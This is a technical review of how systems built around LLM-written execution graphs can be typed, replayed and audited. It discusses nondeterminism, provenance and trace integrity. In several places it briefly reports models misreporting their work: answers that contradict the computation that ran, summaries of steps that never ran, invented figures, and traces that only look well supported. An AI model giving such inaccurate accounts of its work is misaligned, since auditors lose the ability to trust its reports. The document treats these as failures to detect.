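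A designer can use finer types. Bai and colleagues give retrieved facts, image descriptions and checklists separate types, although all three consist largely of text, so their validator can reject a plan that sends a checklist to the operation that draws the image. A data system could similarly give the customer table and the revenue table separate types.

The wildcard type is one of two features of *PlanCompiler* that weaken even its coarse types. The registry's logging operation accepts and returns this type so that a plan can record a value at any point. The validator checks each edge separately and passes any edge with the wildcard type at either end. It would reject an edge from a database connection directly to an operation that exports a table. But if the planner put the logging operation between them, both edges would pass, and the export would fail when it ran.

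An earlier version applied the wildcard only to an edge's target and rejected correct plans in which logging came before another step. The developer fixed this by applying the wildcard to both ends. He could close the gap by declaring that logging returns the same type it receives, so the validator could carry the original type through to the next edge.

The validator does not parse the raw SQL string, so the query may group by the wrong column or name a table that does not exist. A database check before the plan runs would not always help, because an earlier step in the same plan often creates the table that the query reads. To catch these errors, the validator would need to parse the SQL and work out which columns that table will have.

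### Contracts for columns

Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026) describe checks that do cover columns in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*. They work at Bauplan, a company whose platform runs data pipelines written in SQL and Python. For each table that passes between steps, a person or an AI agent can write a data contract. The contract states each column's name and type, whether it may contain nulls (missing values), which values it may hold and which earlier column it comes from.

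The platform uses these contracts at three points. While someone is writing Python, an ordinary type checker can catch some mismatches. Before execution, the platform compares the contracts of neighbouring steps with each other and with its catalogue of stored tables. During execution, it checks each step's input and output data before saving anything. Steps written in SQL don't go through the type checker, so they are first checked just before execution.

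Their example uses the passenger list of the Titanic. One step selects women in first and second class, another computes the average fare for each deck, and a third joins the two tables and keeps the tickets that cost more than average. If the second step's contract no longer includes ticket class, which the third step needs, the platform rejects the pipeline before running it. If the contract still includes the column but the code fails to produce it, the platform detects the error only after the code has run. A check before execution can compare the contracts, but it cannot establish that the code or the data will satisfy them.

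In the running example, a contract for the customer table would list customer, region and status, and the validator could reject a plan that grouped by any other column. Nulls are harder. The left join leaves customer N2 with a null in the revenue column. If the contract forbids nulls there, the platform will stop the run. The planner could repair the plan by replacing the null with zero or by dropping N2 with an inner join. Both repairs satisfy the contract, so someone still has to decide which one the user meant.

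Contracts may also include facts that the platform does not enforce. In the Titanic example, the facts that fares are in British pounds and that each passenger number is unique appear only in the column descriptions. People and models can read these descriptions, but a step that added pounds to dollars would still pass the checks.

A duplicate row would also pass the checks. If customer N1 appeared twice in the customer table, the join would return N1's revenue twice. North's total would be 200 instead of 100, and its average would also double because the number of distinct customers would stay the same. A designer could prevent unit errors by making the unit part of the column's type, and duplicate errors by having the platform test for duplicates when it runs the step.

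Montana and colleagues base their design on failures they saw across millions of jobs, but they do not measure how many errors the contracts prevent. If the same model writes both a step and its contract, it may repeat the same misunderstanding in both, and the check will pass.

### Errors that pass every check

*PlanCompiler* lists three kinds of error that its validator does not catch: invalid parameter values, the content of SQL strings, and graphs that are well-formed but compute the wrong thing. According to the paper, invalid parameter values show up when the program runs. A misspelt column name does, because it makes the operation fail. But a filter for the status "Active" in a table that uses "active" returns no rows, and the program continues with an empty table. A contract that lists the permitted values would help only if the validator also checked the filter's parameter against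 that list.

Checks on structure alone cannot find graphs that compute the wrong thing, including every plan that misreads the request. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own validator, which catches cycles and unreachable nodes but does not detect when a valid graph divides the work badly.

A plan may also have dependencies that its edges don't show. Suppose one node writes a file and another reads it, and both take the file's path as a parameter. If no edge connects them, Kahn's algorithm may put the reading node first, and that node will then fail or use an old version of the file. Lu and colleagues give file operations as an example of these implicit dependencies, which their method does not yet cover.

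*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* found related errors in tasks where one step changes the conditions for another. Only 17% of turns in those tasks ended in an invalid plan, but the gap between model-written plans and the paper's own search method was larger than in any other type of task. Much of that gap came from plans that passed validation but took extra steps or made changes in the wrong order. A validator could detect some of these cases if each operation declared which files and tables it reads and writes. Otherwise the error can appear only when the executor runs the plan.

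## Running the graph and getting the same result again

Developers often call a system that runs stored plans reproducible or deterministic, and they may mean any of these:

- Replay: running the stored plan again on the stored data gives the same result.
- Compilation: turning the same plan into code again gives the same program.
- Asking again: putting the same question to the model again gives the same plan.

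Ordinary software can guarantee replay and compilation, but not that a model will write the same plan twice.

Compilation is the easiest step to reproduce. *PlanCompiler* copies ready-made functions, so the same plan always gives the same program as long as the compiler settles every open choice by a fixed rule. In the running example, both load nodes are ready at the start, so a compiler that chose their order at random could write two different programs, though both would return the same region. If a compiler also measures the data and the machine, as the generator of Balis and colleagues does, those measurements have to match too.

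### Equal parameters, equal results

The formula R = T(D, x) from Adamidis and colleagues, in which a fixed tool T computes the result R, guarantees equal results for two runs i and j on the same data D if the model supplies the same parameters x:

```
if x_i = x_j, then T(D, x_i) = T(D, x_j)
```

The model chooses the parameters x after reading the prompt and the tool's list of permitted inputs, and the formula does not guarantee that it will choose the same x each time. Adamidis and colleagues split the variation in results into a part from execution, which is zero by construction, and a part from the model's choice of parameters. The second part was close to zero in their tests, where the tool allowed few choices.

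In an execution graph the model chooses much more, because T is the executor with its registry and x is the whole plan, including the type of join. Suppose the model writes a "left" join on Monday, which keeps customer N2. North's average is 100 / 2 = 50 and South's is 150 / 2 = 75, so the answer is South. On Tuesday the model writes an "inner" join, which drops N2. North's average is now 100 / 1 = 100, so the answer is North. Replaying either plan reproduces its original answer.

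### What to store for a replay

*Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines* (Guntupalli, 2026) describes the state of a run as S = (D, R, θ, σ), where D is the input document, R the ordered list of rules, θ the settings and σ the version of the system. The system is deterministic if every run from the same state gives the same output. By this definition, if a replay gives a different output, the recorded state is missing something that affects the result. Guntupalli's system checks contracts with fixed rules and uses a model only to explain the findings afterwards. In 300 test runs, 20 on each of 15 documents, every run on the same document gave the same findings.

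A replay of the running example needs these items:

| Stored item | In the running example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | nodes, edges and parameters | the model writes a new plan with another join |
| Data version | both tables as they stood at the first run | late payments change the averages |
| Code and library versions | the functions behind "join" and "ratio" | an update changes how a function treats missing values |
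| Random seeds | none, unless a node draws a sample of customers | the replay draws different customers |
| Calendar dates | 1 July to 30 September 2026 | "last quarter" moves on |

A random seed is the starting value for a program that generates random numbers, and the same seed gives the same numbers. The planner should write the first and last day of a period into the plan, because the meaning of a relative date changes over time. If a user asks about "last quarter" in November 2026 and the system stores those words, a replay in January 2027 will cover October to December. Exact dates also let a reader see whether the planner used the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal quarter.

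Even a complete record may not reproduce every digit. Adamidis and colleagues ran their tool four times on one dataset. Two output files were identical, but a third differed in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient because of rounding. A system that compares replays has to define "the same" as either identical files or values within a stated tolerance. A tiny difference can change which region ranks first only if the top regions are nearly tied.

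In some systems, "replay" means copying stored outputs without running anything. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) describes a framework that logs each action of an agent with its inputs, parameters, seeds, outputs and a hash of its software environment, which is a short code computed from the environment that in practice changes whenever the environment does. In a five-step test, the agent trained a program to classify breast tumours, and the replay returned the original accuracy of 0.9877 without repeating the training. The log also let a user change one parameter and reuse all the earlier steps.

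Copying the stored answer restores exactly what the user saw, but it would return 0.9877 even if the training code no longer worked. A reviewer has to rerun the stored plan to find out whether it still produces that answer. The test also shows that an agent's final number can be stable without any record. An agent without a log reached the same accuracy as a fixed script, but left nothing from which a reviewer could repeat its steps.

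### Why a model varies even at temperature zero

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same question should produce the same plan. At higher temperatures, a seed can make the random choice repeatable. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this random choice, and that the scores themselves can also differ between runs.

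The scores differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the sum rounds to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1.

A server usually handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch determines how it groups the additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. The server computes (a + b) + (c + d) when a request is alone, but adds the numbers one after another when three other requests share the batch. Because the order of additions affects rounding, the last digits of a model's scores can depend on how busy the server is.

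Such small differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 steps when each text was run alone and when it was run in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps, all among the 4.3% where the two highest scores were within 0.05 of each other.

One changed token can change all the text after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a plan for the running example, the join types "left" and "inner" may be just as close in probability.

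Commercial models in current use also give different outputs for the same prompt. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven models through two services each. The models read documents about blood glucose meters, judged whether a requirement was satisfied, gave a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts five times on each of two days. All 14 combinations of model and service gave different outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one judgment. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its judgment on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service, and GPT-6 Astra changed its judgment on six through OpenAI's.

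Most of these services do not let a user fix the temperature. Eight of the 14 rejected a temperature of zero, and the four from Google accept the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. The only model that ran at zero, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its judgment on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Reducing the amount of reasoning made judgments less consistent in seven of the eight cases where Suzuki could try it. Judging long documents is a different task from writing a short plan, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a plan would change. But they show that a user of a commercial model cannot count on getting the same plan each time.

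A strict output format does not remove the variation either. Guntupalli had a model analyse six documents three times each, with software forcing its output to follow a JSON schema. All three outputs differed for every document, though some variation was likely at the temperature used, 0.7.

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can get more repeatable output by using software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts were identical. Suzuki used it to serve Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. When Suzuki switched the feature off and sent eight requests at a time, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the judgment varied on five.

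The feature makes a server slower. Suzuki's test with simultaneous requests took 18% longer with it, and Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. Their own system instead fills up each batch to a fixed size, and it handled 15% to 324% more work than servers with a fixed order of additions. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent arithmetic is not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores partial results must also give the model the same input each time.

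These guarantees hold only while the hardware and software stay the same. Suzuki's outputs changed with the type of graphics processor and the server's scheduling settings. A new version of the model or a reworded question can also lead to a different plan. Even if asking the model again produces the same plan today, storing the plan is a more reliable way to repeat the analysis next year.

### One analysis on four platforms

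In May 2026 Adamidis and colleagues published a small experiment that compares a fixed tool with models that write their own analysis. The data came from a photoluminescence measurement, which records the light a material emits after a light source has excited it. One aim was to find the exponent b in I = aP^b, which describes how the brightness I grows with the power P of the light source. Four platforms received the same data file and the same prompt, and each ran four times:

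| Platform | Valid runs | Exponent b | Standard deviation of b | Spread in peak intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamidis and colleagues' tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | 0.000 | under 0.01% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 0.041 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 0.010 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | about 0.24 | not reported | not reported |

The commercial models changed their methods from run to run, as well as their numbers. GPT-5.5 found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and corrected for background light in different ways. Claude used a different range of wavelengths every time. Its exponents stayed close to the tool's, but in most runs it analysed the wrong feature of the spectrum. Gemini missed a necessary unit conversion in all four runs, so its results were useless.

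Sixteen runs on one dataset are not enough to establish how often these models vary in general. The tool also had an advantage because the researcher's choices about fitting and wavelengths were already built into it, while the commercial models had to make those choices themselves. A model given the full procedure in its prompt might have varied less. The results support the conclusion that fixing the procedure in software removed a large source of variation in this case.

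Getting the same result again did not make the procedure correct. When Adamidis and colleagues interviewed the researcher whose method they were copying, seven of her 30 answers contradicted the first version of the tool, which would have repeated its mistakes on every run.

### Kim and Ailamaki's versioned record

Kim and Ailamaki propose a system, in a paper from July 2026, that keeps one plan for a whole project and lets the model only edit it. The system works as follows:

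1. It stores every dataset, program, software environment and result as an artifact with a name and a version. Nobody can overwrite an artifact. A change creates a new version, which records a hash of its content and the exact versions of its inputs.
2. Each operation declares which artifacts it reads and which one it writes, and it may touch nothing else.
3. Before an operation runs, the executor looks up the current version of each input. It hashes these versions together with the kind of software that runs the operation. The resulting hash is the operation's signature.
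4. If the system already holds a result with that signature, the executor reuses it. Otherwise it runs the operation and adds the result to the record.
5. When an artifact gets a new version, the executor marks an operation as stale, or out of date, only if the part it reads has changed.

Suppose that the accounts department finds a missing payment of 60 from customer N2 for last quarter and adds it to the revenue table. With the left join, and with each node's code and parameters counted among its inputs, the executor would do the following:

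| Node | Signature | Executor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| load customers | same | reuses result | four customers |
| filter customers | same | reuses result | four active customers |
| load revenue | new | runs | table now includes N2's payment |
| filter revenue | new | runs | four payments instead of three |
| join | new | runs | N2 now has revenue of 60 |
| revenue per customer | new | runs | North 80, South 75 |
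| take top | new | runs | North |

The answer changes from South to North, and the record keeps both answers. Replaying the plan on the old version of the revenue table still returns South, so a reviewer can see that only the data changed, not the plan.

If the missing payment had belonged to an earlier quarter, the two revenue nodes would still have run. But the filter would have returned the same three payments, so "join" and everything after it could have kept their old results. That would save little time here, but in Kim and Ailamaki's example, one step is a training run that takes four hours on a graphics processor.

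To make a repeated request more likely to give the same result, the system also caches the model's edits to the plan. Before calling the model, it tidies up the wording of the request and hashes a view of the project, which contains the relevant part of the plan and the current versions of its artifacts. If the cache contains the same request with the same view, the system applies the cached edit instead of calling the model.

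This works only while the project stays the same. N2's payment creates a new version of the revenue table, which changes the view, so the same question the next day would go to the model again. The model's input would include the existing plan, so a different plan would be less likely but still possible. A user who wants last month's analysis on this month's data would therefore do better to rerun the stored plan than to repeat the question. If the first plan was based on a misreading of the question, the cache also gives that plan to everyone who asks the question again.

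Kim and Ailamaki reduce the design to five rules:

- Determinism (D1): an operation's output depends only on its recorded inputs, so running it again gives an identical file.
- Append-only storage (D2): the record never overwrites a version.
- Confinement (D3): the model's edit of the plan is the only step that involves chance.
- Idempotence (D4): the same request over the same view gives the same edit, and so the same result.
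- Evidence gate (D5): only results of executed operations enter the record.

The last rule deals with invented numbers, such as the accuracy of 94% in Kim and Ailamaki's example. The model can write such a number in its notes or add an operation that measures it, but only the operation's result enters the record. The rule ensures that a measurement took place, but the model may still have chosen the wrong thing to measure.

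D1 is demanding. A stray difference in the fifth decimal, like the one in the photoluminescence tool, would break it even though no researcher would care. Developers would have to control the order of additions in every operation or accept a tolerance, which D1 does not allow.

The paper presents a design and reports no measurements. Parts of the design have long been in use. Programs such as Make and Bazel, for example, already rebuild only the files that a change affects. The part that involves a language model remains untested, including how often a user's request would match one in the cache. Kim and Ailamaki promise a full version with a prototype and early results, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

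### When a node itself calls a model

The executor in this design never calls a model. If a project needs a model's judgments on a set of documents, those judgments have to enter the graph as a stored artifact, like any other data. Other systems, such as BatchDAG, allow model calls inside the graph, for example to judge transcripts of sales meetings. These systems can store and replay the output of such a step, but running the step again may give a different output, for the same reasons that plans vary.

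Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, build their system, which they call execution lineage, around this distinction. Each node v has an identity:

```
k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u for every node u directly before v})
```

Here h is a hash function, σ_v is the node's specification and x_v is a hash of its inputs. If the node's identity has not changed, the system restores the stored output, even if a model wrote it. Otherwise, the system runs the node again.

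Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about expanding medical appointments by video, with GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 0.7. In two comparison conditions, the model received the old memo and the current sources and wrote an update. In one of these, the model was also told what had changed. The graph system received the dependencies between documents and a list of what to recompute. They ran each condition three times on each of two tasks.

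In the first task, the new material was about recruiting staff and was irrelevant to the memo. The graph system left the memo untouched in all three runs. Without the graph, the model rewrote the memo every time. It added recruiting material in two of three runs, and in all three when it was told what had changed. The graph system processed 382 input tokens, compared with about 11,700 without the graph.

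In the second task, someone added a requirement that the expansion must not increase the first year's budget. Every memo included the requirement, but the graph system scored 1.00 for agreement between the memo and the documents behind it, while both comparison conditions scored 0.50. The graph system took longer, 74 seconds compared with 39 and 31, because it updated the documents one after another.

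The first result follows almost directly from the design, since the graph shows that the memo does not depend on recruiting and the software therefore leaves it unchanged. The finding that the model still rewrote the memo after being told what had changed is more informative. Three runs of two tasks in one subject area are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The system also depends on a correct graph. If someone had left out an edge, the system would have kept a memo that needed an update.

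The choice of what to hash matters more when a node calls a model. In Rosen and Rosen's formula, a node's identity includes the identities of the nodes before it. If someone added a payment from an earlier quarter, every later node would get a new identity and run again, even though the filtered data stayed the same. Rerunning a join would waste only a little time, but rerunning a node that calls a model could produce new text or a new judgment from unchanged evidence. Kim and Ailamaki's rule would avoid these reruns because it checks whether the part of the data an operation reads has changed.

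A stored judgment also doesn't show how consistently the model would reach it. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its judgment on 11 of 70 prompts but cited different passages on 23. A reviewer who replays a stored output sees the same judgment and quotation every time, so checking for this variation requires calling the model several times and comparing the answers.

An organisation can recompute a model's output exactly if it controls the whole system. Suzuki built such a system, which extracts text from documents, finds relevant passages and has Gemma 4 judge them. It repeated 776 assessments based on 337 documents after interruptions, in different orders, on another machine and on a later day. The hashes matched at every stage, as long as the type of graphics processor and the server's settings stayed the same. Users of commercial models cannot control these conditions, so they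 need to store the output, along with the prompt and the name of the model and service that produced it.

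## Tracing an answer back to its data and operations

When the system answers "South", an auditor with the trace can ask which operations and rows produced that answer, whether a different input would have changed it, and whether the written answer matches what the executor returned. Provenance is the information that links a result to the data and operations that produced it.

### Steps and rows

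Coarse provenance shows which step passed data to which. The edges of an execution graph already contain it, so a reviewer can follow them from "take top" back to the two tables. Fine provenance identifies the rows or cells that contributed to a result. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) describes lineage as the set of input rows used to produce a result. With the left join, the lineage of South's average of 75 is four rows: the customer rows for S1 and S2 and their two payments.

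Coarse provenance is often enough to find a mismatched input. *An Analysis Graph for Statistical Genetics Agents* (Dorn, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that records the datasets, commands, software versions and results of an agent's analysis. One of its standard queries returns every file that a result depends on, directly or indirectly. In a nine-stage analysis of inflammatory bowel disease, the patient data and one reference file used different numbering systems for positions in the genome. The graph listed the system for each, so the agent noticed the mismatch and converted the coordinates. Dorn and colleagues have not yet tested whether an agent without the graph would have missed the mismatch. They also warn that the graph may hold outdated descriptions, treat incompatible versions as compatible, or lack a statistical assumption that an expert would have added.

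Fine-grained provenance can help users who cannot read a query. Deutch and colleagues' system answers questions such as "Which organisations have authors who published at database conferences after 2005?" For each organisation in the answer, it writes a sentence that names an author, a paper, the conference and the year. If the translation into a query had left out "after 2005", the list of organisations would still look normal, but a sentence about a paper from 1998 would reveal the mistake. One result may depend on thousands of rows, so the system can also group these explanations or replace them with counts.

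### What would change the answer

The four rows in the lineage of South's average do not fully explain why South came first, because the ranking also depends on two North customers, N1 and N2, who are not in that lineage. North would have won if N1 had paid more than 150, which would have raised North's average above 75, or if N2 had been inactive, which would have raised it to 100.

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, define provenance in terms of dependency, where part of an output depends on part of the input if changing that part of the input could change that part of the output. They label every part of the input, from a single cell to a whole table, and attach these labels to parts of the output. The labels on a part of the output are correct if they include every part of the input on which it depends. Attaching every label to every part of the output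 would be correct but useless, so an auditor wants the smallest correct set.

No program can always find that smallest set. The proof uses a query of this form:

```
q(x, y) = (e(x) = e'(x)) or y
```

Here e and e' are any two queries on a database x, and y is an extra input that is true or false. If e and e' give the same result on every database, q is always true, so its output depends on nothing and needs no labels. If they differ on some database, q is false there whenever y is false, so its output needs at least one label. A program that always found the smallest set of labels could therefore decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which is known to be impossible for the query language that Cheney and colleagues use.

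Two methods compute sets of input parts that may be too large but never omit a part that matters to the answer. The first carries labels along while the query runs. A sum receives the labels of all the numbers in it, and a value that depends on a condition also receives the condition's labels. This can attach more labels than necessary. For example, subtracting a table from itself always gives an empty result, but the method still attaches the labels of the table's contents. The second method analyses the query before it runs and is less precise.

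For totals by group, this method attaches to each total the group column of every row but only the amounts in that group. In the running example, South's total revenue would depend on the region of all four customers, because moving N1 to South would add 100, but not on how much N1 paid. N2's missing payment has no row to label, but the label of the whole revenue table covers it, since a new payment would change the table. The query language has no nulls, so a designer would have to extend the method to handle the left join.

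An auditor who suspects a particular input can change it, replay the plan and compare the answers. Dependency analysis is more useful when the auditor does not know which of many inputs to suspect.

### Seven conditions and a contract

Dutta and Moharir include the match between the written answer and the output among their seven conditions of trace integrity:

| Condition | What it requires | A failure in the running example |
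|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The trace records the measure, filters, grouping, period and join | It contains only "South: 75" |
| Executable | It contains a query, program or plan that software can run or check | It contains only an explanation in prose |
| Schema-valid | The tables and columns it names exist | It groups by "sales_office", which is not a column |
| Operator-faithful | The operations carry out the computation the user intended | It computes total revenue per region |
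| Replayable | Running it again on the same data and software gives the same result | It does not identify the version of the revenue table |
| Answer-consistent | The final answer follows from the executed computation | The executor returns South, but the answer names North |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation, its assumptions and any failure | It does not record the decision to count N2 |

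A system that records only executed results still needs a separate check that its answers are consistent with them, because a model can name the wrong region when it turns a stored result into a sentence.

To make these conditions checkable, Dutta and Moharir propose an execution contract, a short structured record that the model writes before or alongside the query, by default before it sees any data values. A contract for the running example could look like this:

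```json
{
  "intent": "region with the highest revenue per active customer",
  "period": ["2026-07-01", "2026-09-30"],
  "tables": ["customers", "revenue"],
  "join": {"on": "customer", "how": "left"},
  "filters": ["status = 'active'", "payment falls within period"],
  "group_by": "region",
  "metric": {"numerator": "SUM(revenue)",
             "denominator": "COUNT(DISTINCT customer)"},
  "assumptions": ["active customers without revenue count as zero"],
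  "plan": ["filter", "join", "group", "compute metric", "take top"],
  "verification": "passed",
  "answer": "South"
}
```

A complete record would also contain the query. Software could then check whether the query's join, filters and metric match the contract, and whether the answer is the region the query returned. In a system with an execution graph, the plan already contains most of these entries, and the contract mainly adds the intent, the assumptions and the answer.

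A contract's usefulness depends on how detailed it is. Dutta and Moharir's printed example specifies the columns to join but not the kind of join, and gives the period as "last_quarter". A query that keeps N2 and a query that drops it would both satisfy this contract, even though they return different regions.

### Correct answers from wrong computations

A wrong computation can return the right answer. Total revenue is 100 in North and 150 in South, so a plan that compared totals instead of averages would also return South. If South gained two more active customers with no revenue, its average would fall to 37.5 and the right answer would become North, but the faulty plan would still return South.

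Dutta and Moharir measure such cases with the Correct Answer / Invalid Trace (CAIT) rate:

```
CAIT = (correct answers whose trace fails the check) / (all correct answers)
```

They tested it on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of text-to-SQL questions with reference queries. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each question with each of three prompts, which asked for SQL alone, a short summary of the operations followed by SQL, or a contract followed by SQL. Software compared the operations in each generated query with those in the reference query.

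| | SQL alone | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that ran | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Traces that passed | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Correct answers whose trace failed | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| CAIT rate | 55.0% | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 31.5–76.9% | 36.4–79.3% | 25.6–67.2% |

The differences between the prompts show very little, because each rate rests on 24 or fewer correct answers and the intervals overlap widely. The SQL-alone and contract-first prompts produced the same number of correct answers with failed traces, and the contract-first rate was lower only because that prompt produced four more correct answers overall. Dutta and Moharir decline to rank the prompts by this measure.

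Among the queries that ran, traces passed the check for 31 of the 66 correct answers (47%) and 91 of the 183 wrong ones (50%), so answers that passed were no more likely to be right than those that failed. This may be because the check looks for missing filters, but its list of failures does not include filters with the wrong value.

A trace that differs from the reference can still be correct. For example, a query may filter customers before or after joining them to their payments and return the same result. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that some BIRD questions have several valid queries, and that their software may reject a valid query when it cannot establish that it is equivalent to the reference. The 35 correct answers with failed traces therefore include both flawed queries that happened to return the right answer and valid queries that the software rejected, and the experiment does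 not show how many there were of each.

Better software could reduce the false alarms but not eliminate them, because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries. A practical test is to run both queries on several altered versions of the data. For example, adding the two extra customers in South would show whether one query computes averages and the other totals. If the results differ on any version, the queries are not equivalent, though both may still be reasonable interpretations of the question. Queries that agree on every version tested are probably equivalent, but their results might still differ on a version that nobody tried.

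### Can another model follow the written steps?

The summaries in this experiment were an unreliable record of what was computed. With that prompt, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. A reviewer who read only the summary would sometimes have approved a computation that never ran.

*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests written steps by giving them to another model. One model, the analyst, writes a workflow in ordinary language, then code and a conclusion. A second model, the inspector, receives only the workflow and a few details, such as the names of the data files, and writes its own code. The workflow counts as reproducible if both programs give the same result. Suppose a workflow for the running example only called for average revenue per active customer in each region. The analyst might keep N2 and the inspector might drop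 it, and their different answers would reveal a choice the workflow had left out.

The published study covers 15 pairs of models and 1,032 tasks. An earlier version, *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (2025), gives detailed results for five analyst models, with GPT-4o as the inspector. On the hardest of its three test sets, 55% of o3-mini's workflows were reproducible with an ordinary prompt. The share rose to 60% when the prompt asked for a workflow that a person could follow without other help, and to 72% when the model could redo analyses that had failed the inspection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share ranged from 13% to 28%, depending on the prompt. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

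Reproducible workflows were also more often correct. This may be partly because easy tasks are easier both to describe and to get right. Redoing failed analyses raised their accuracy by about four percentage points on average, although a second attempt might have helped even without the inspector's feedback.

Reproducible answers were still often wrong. On the hardest test set, no combination of model and prompt was correct on more than 36% of tasks. Two human analysts, who split the tasks and spent about 240 hours on them, reached 66.5% for both correctness and reproducibility. With the best prompt, o3-mini was more reproducible than the humans but roughly half as accurate. Zeng and colleagues warn that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake, for instance if both drop N2 when the user wanted to count every active customer.

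A typed plan avoids the gaps this test detects, because the executor runs the recorded operations and does not have to infer a missing step. The test is more relevant to explanations that accompany a plan and to plans that contain free text.

### Complete chains to the wrong evidence

A trace can link every step and still lead to the wrong source. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies' financial reports. The system selects passages by following a graph, and each passage has a chain from the company to the filing, the page and the passage itself.

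Lunyakin's audit checked whether the identifier stored in each chain belonged to the selected passage, and in the first run some did not. Several passages could share an edge, but each edge stored only one citation identifier, so a later passage could overwrite an earlier one's. Because the chains were still connected, an audit that only counted complete chains would have produced a perfect result, even though some citations might have pointed to the wrong evidence. Lunyakin corrected the design before the final run, in which all 426 selected passages had the right identifier.

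Another of the audit's checks is still weak because it confirms only that the system recorded a path to each passage. It does not check whether the path starts from a term in the question, has no gaps and uses only edges that exist in the graph. To establish this, the audit would have to rebuild each path from the graph instead of relying on the record.

The trace revealed a weakness in the system. When asked for Amazon's net income in fiscal year 2019, the system answered correctly, but two of its top three passages concerned 2017. The trace shows that this happened because the software excludes passages about other companies but treats the year only as a preference. Across all questions that named a period, about one in five selected passages came from the wrong period. For the Amazon question, an ordinary keyword search ranked a Nike filing first, and its record contained only similarity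 scores.

Complete chains did not ensure that the written answers cited the right passages. On 145 questions, the graph's citations scored 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing sources, slightly higher than the 0.463 for keyword search. The graph did not improve accuracy, with 11.0% of answers correct compared with 11.7% for keyword search. The test used a small model and only 189 passages, which included all the right ones, so it does not show how the system would perform on full reports.

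### Who writes and keeps the trace

Auditors rarely have time to check a whole trace. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) propose turning an agent's report into a verification graph to help them choose what to check. The graph would contain the report's separate claims, the evidence for each claim, the dependencies between claims, a record of the process, and the effort needed for checking. In their invented example, an agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, 5.8 points above an earlier method. Rerunning the new method would take about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and would only confirm the 58.1. Comparing two stored settings would take about three seconds and show that the earlier method's score came from a different version of the test.

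The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiment. Qian and Ge also point out that the system under review produces the claims, links and records that the auditor relies on, a weakness that applies to other traces too. The system may omit evidence by accident, or its training may have rewarded records that merely look well supported.

How much an auditor can rely on a link therefore depends on where it came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents. They distinguish links that the running software records, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares, such as a citation in its answer. They consider declared links the weakest. In the running example, the executor can record every link as it passes data between nodes. In Dorn and colleagues' system, the agent writes the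 links into the graph after each command, so an auditor also has to trust the agent's account.

Inferred links matter most when a node calls a model. Software can record which sales transcripts a model received, but not which of them affected its output. To find out, someone would have to remove a transcript and rerun the node, several times if the output varies between runs.

Wang and colleagues also looked at whether anyone could alter a trace afterwards. None of the systems they compared reported a tamper-evident log, which is one where a reader can detect such changes. As the systems are described, whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the record. That is acceptable when developers use a trace to find their own mistakes, but not when an outside auditor must rely on a trace kept by the audited organisation. The survey does not cover every system, and because it relies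 on published descriptions, it may miss protections that developers did not mention.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Editing an old entry then breaks the link to the next one. The operator could still recompute all the later hashes, so someone outside the organisation has to hold a copy of the latest hash. Kim and Ailamaki's versioned record would need the same precaution, because its hashes reveal a change only to someone who can compare them with the originals.

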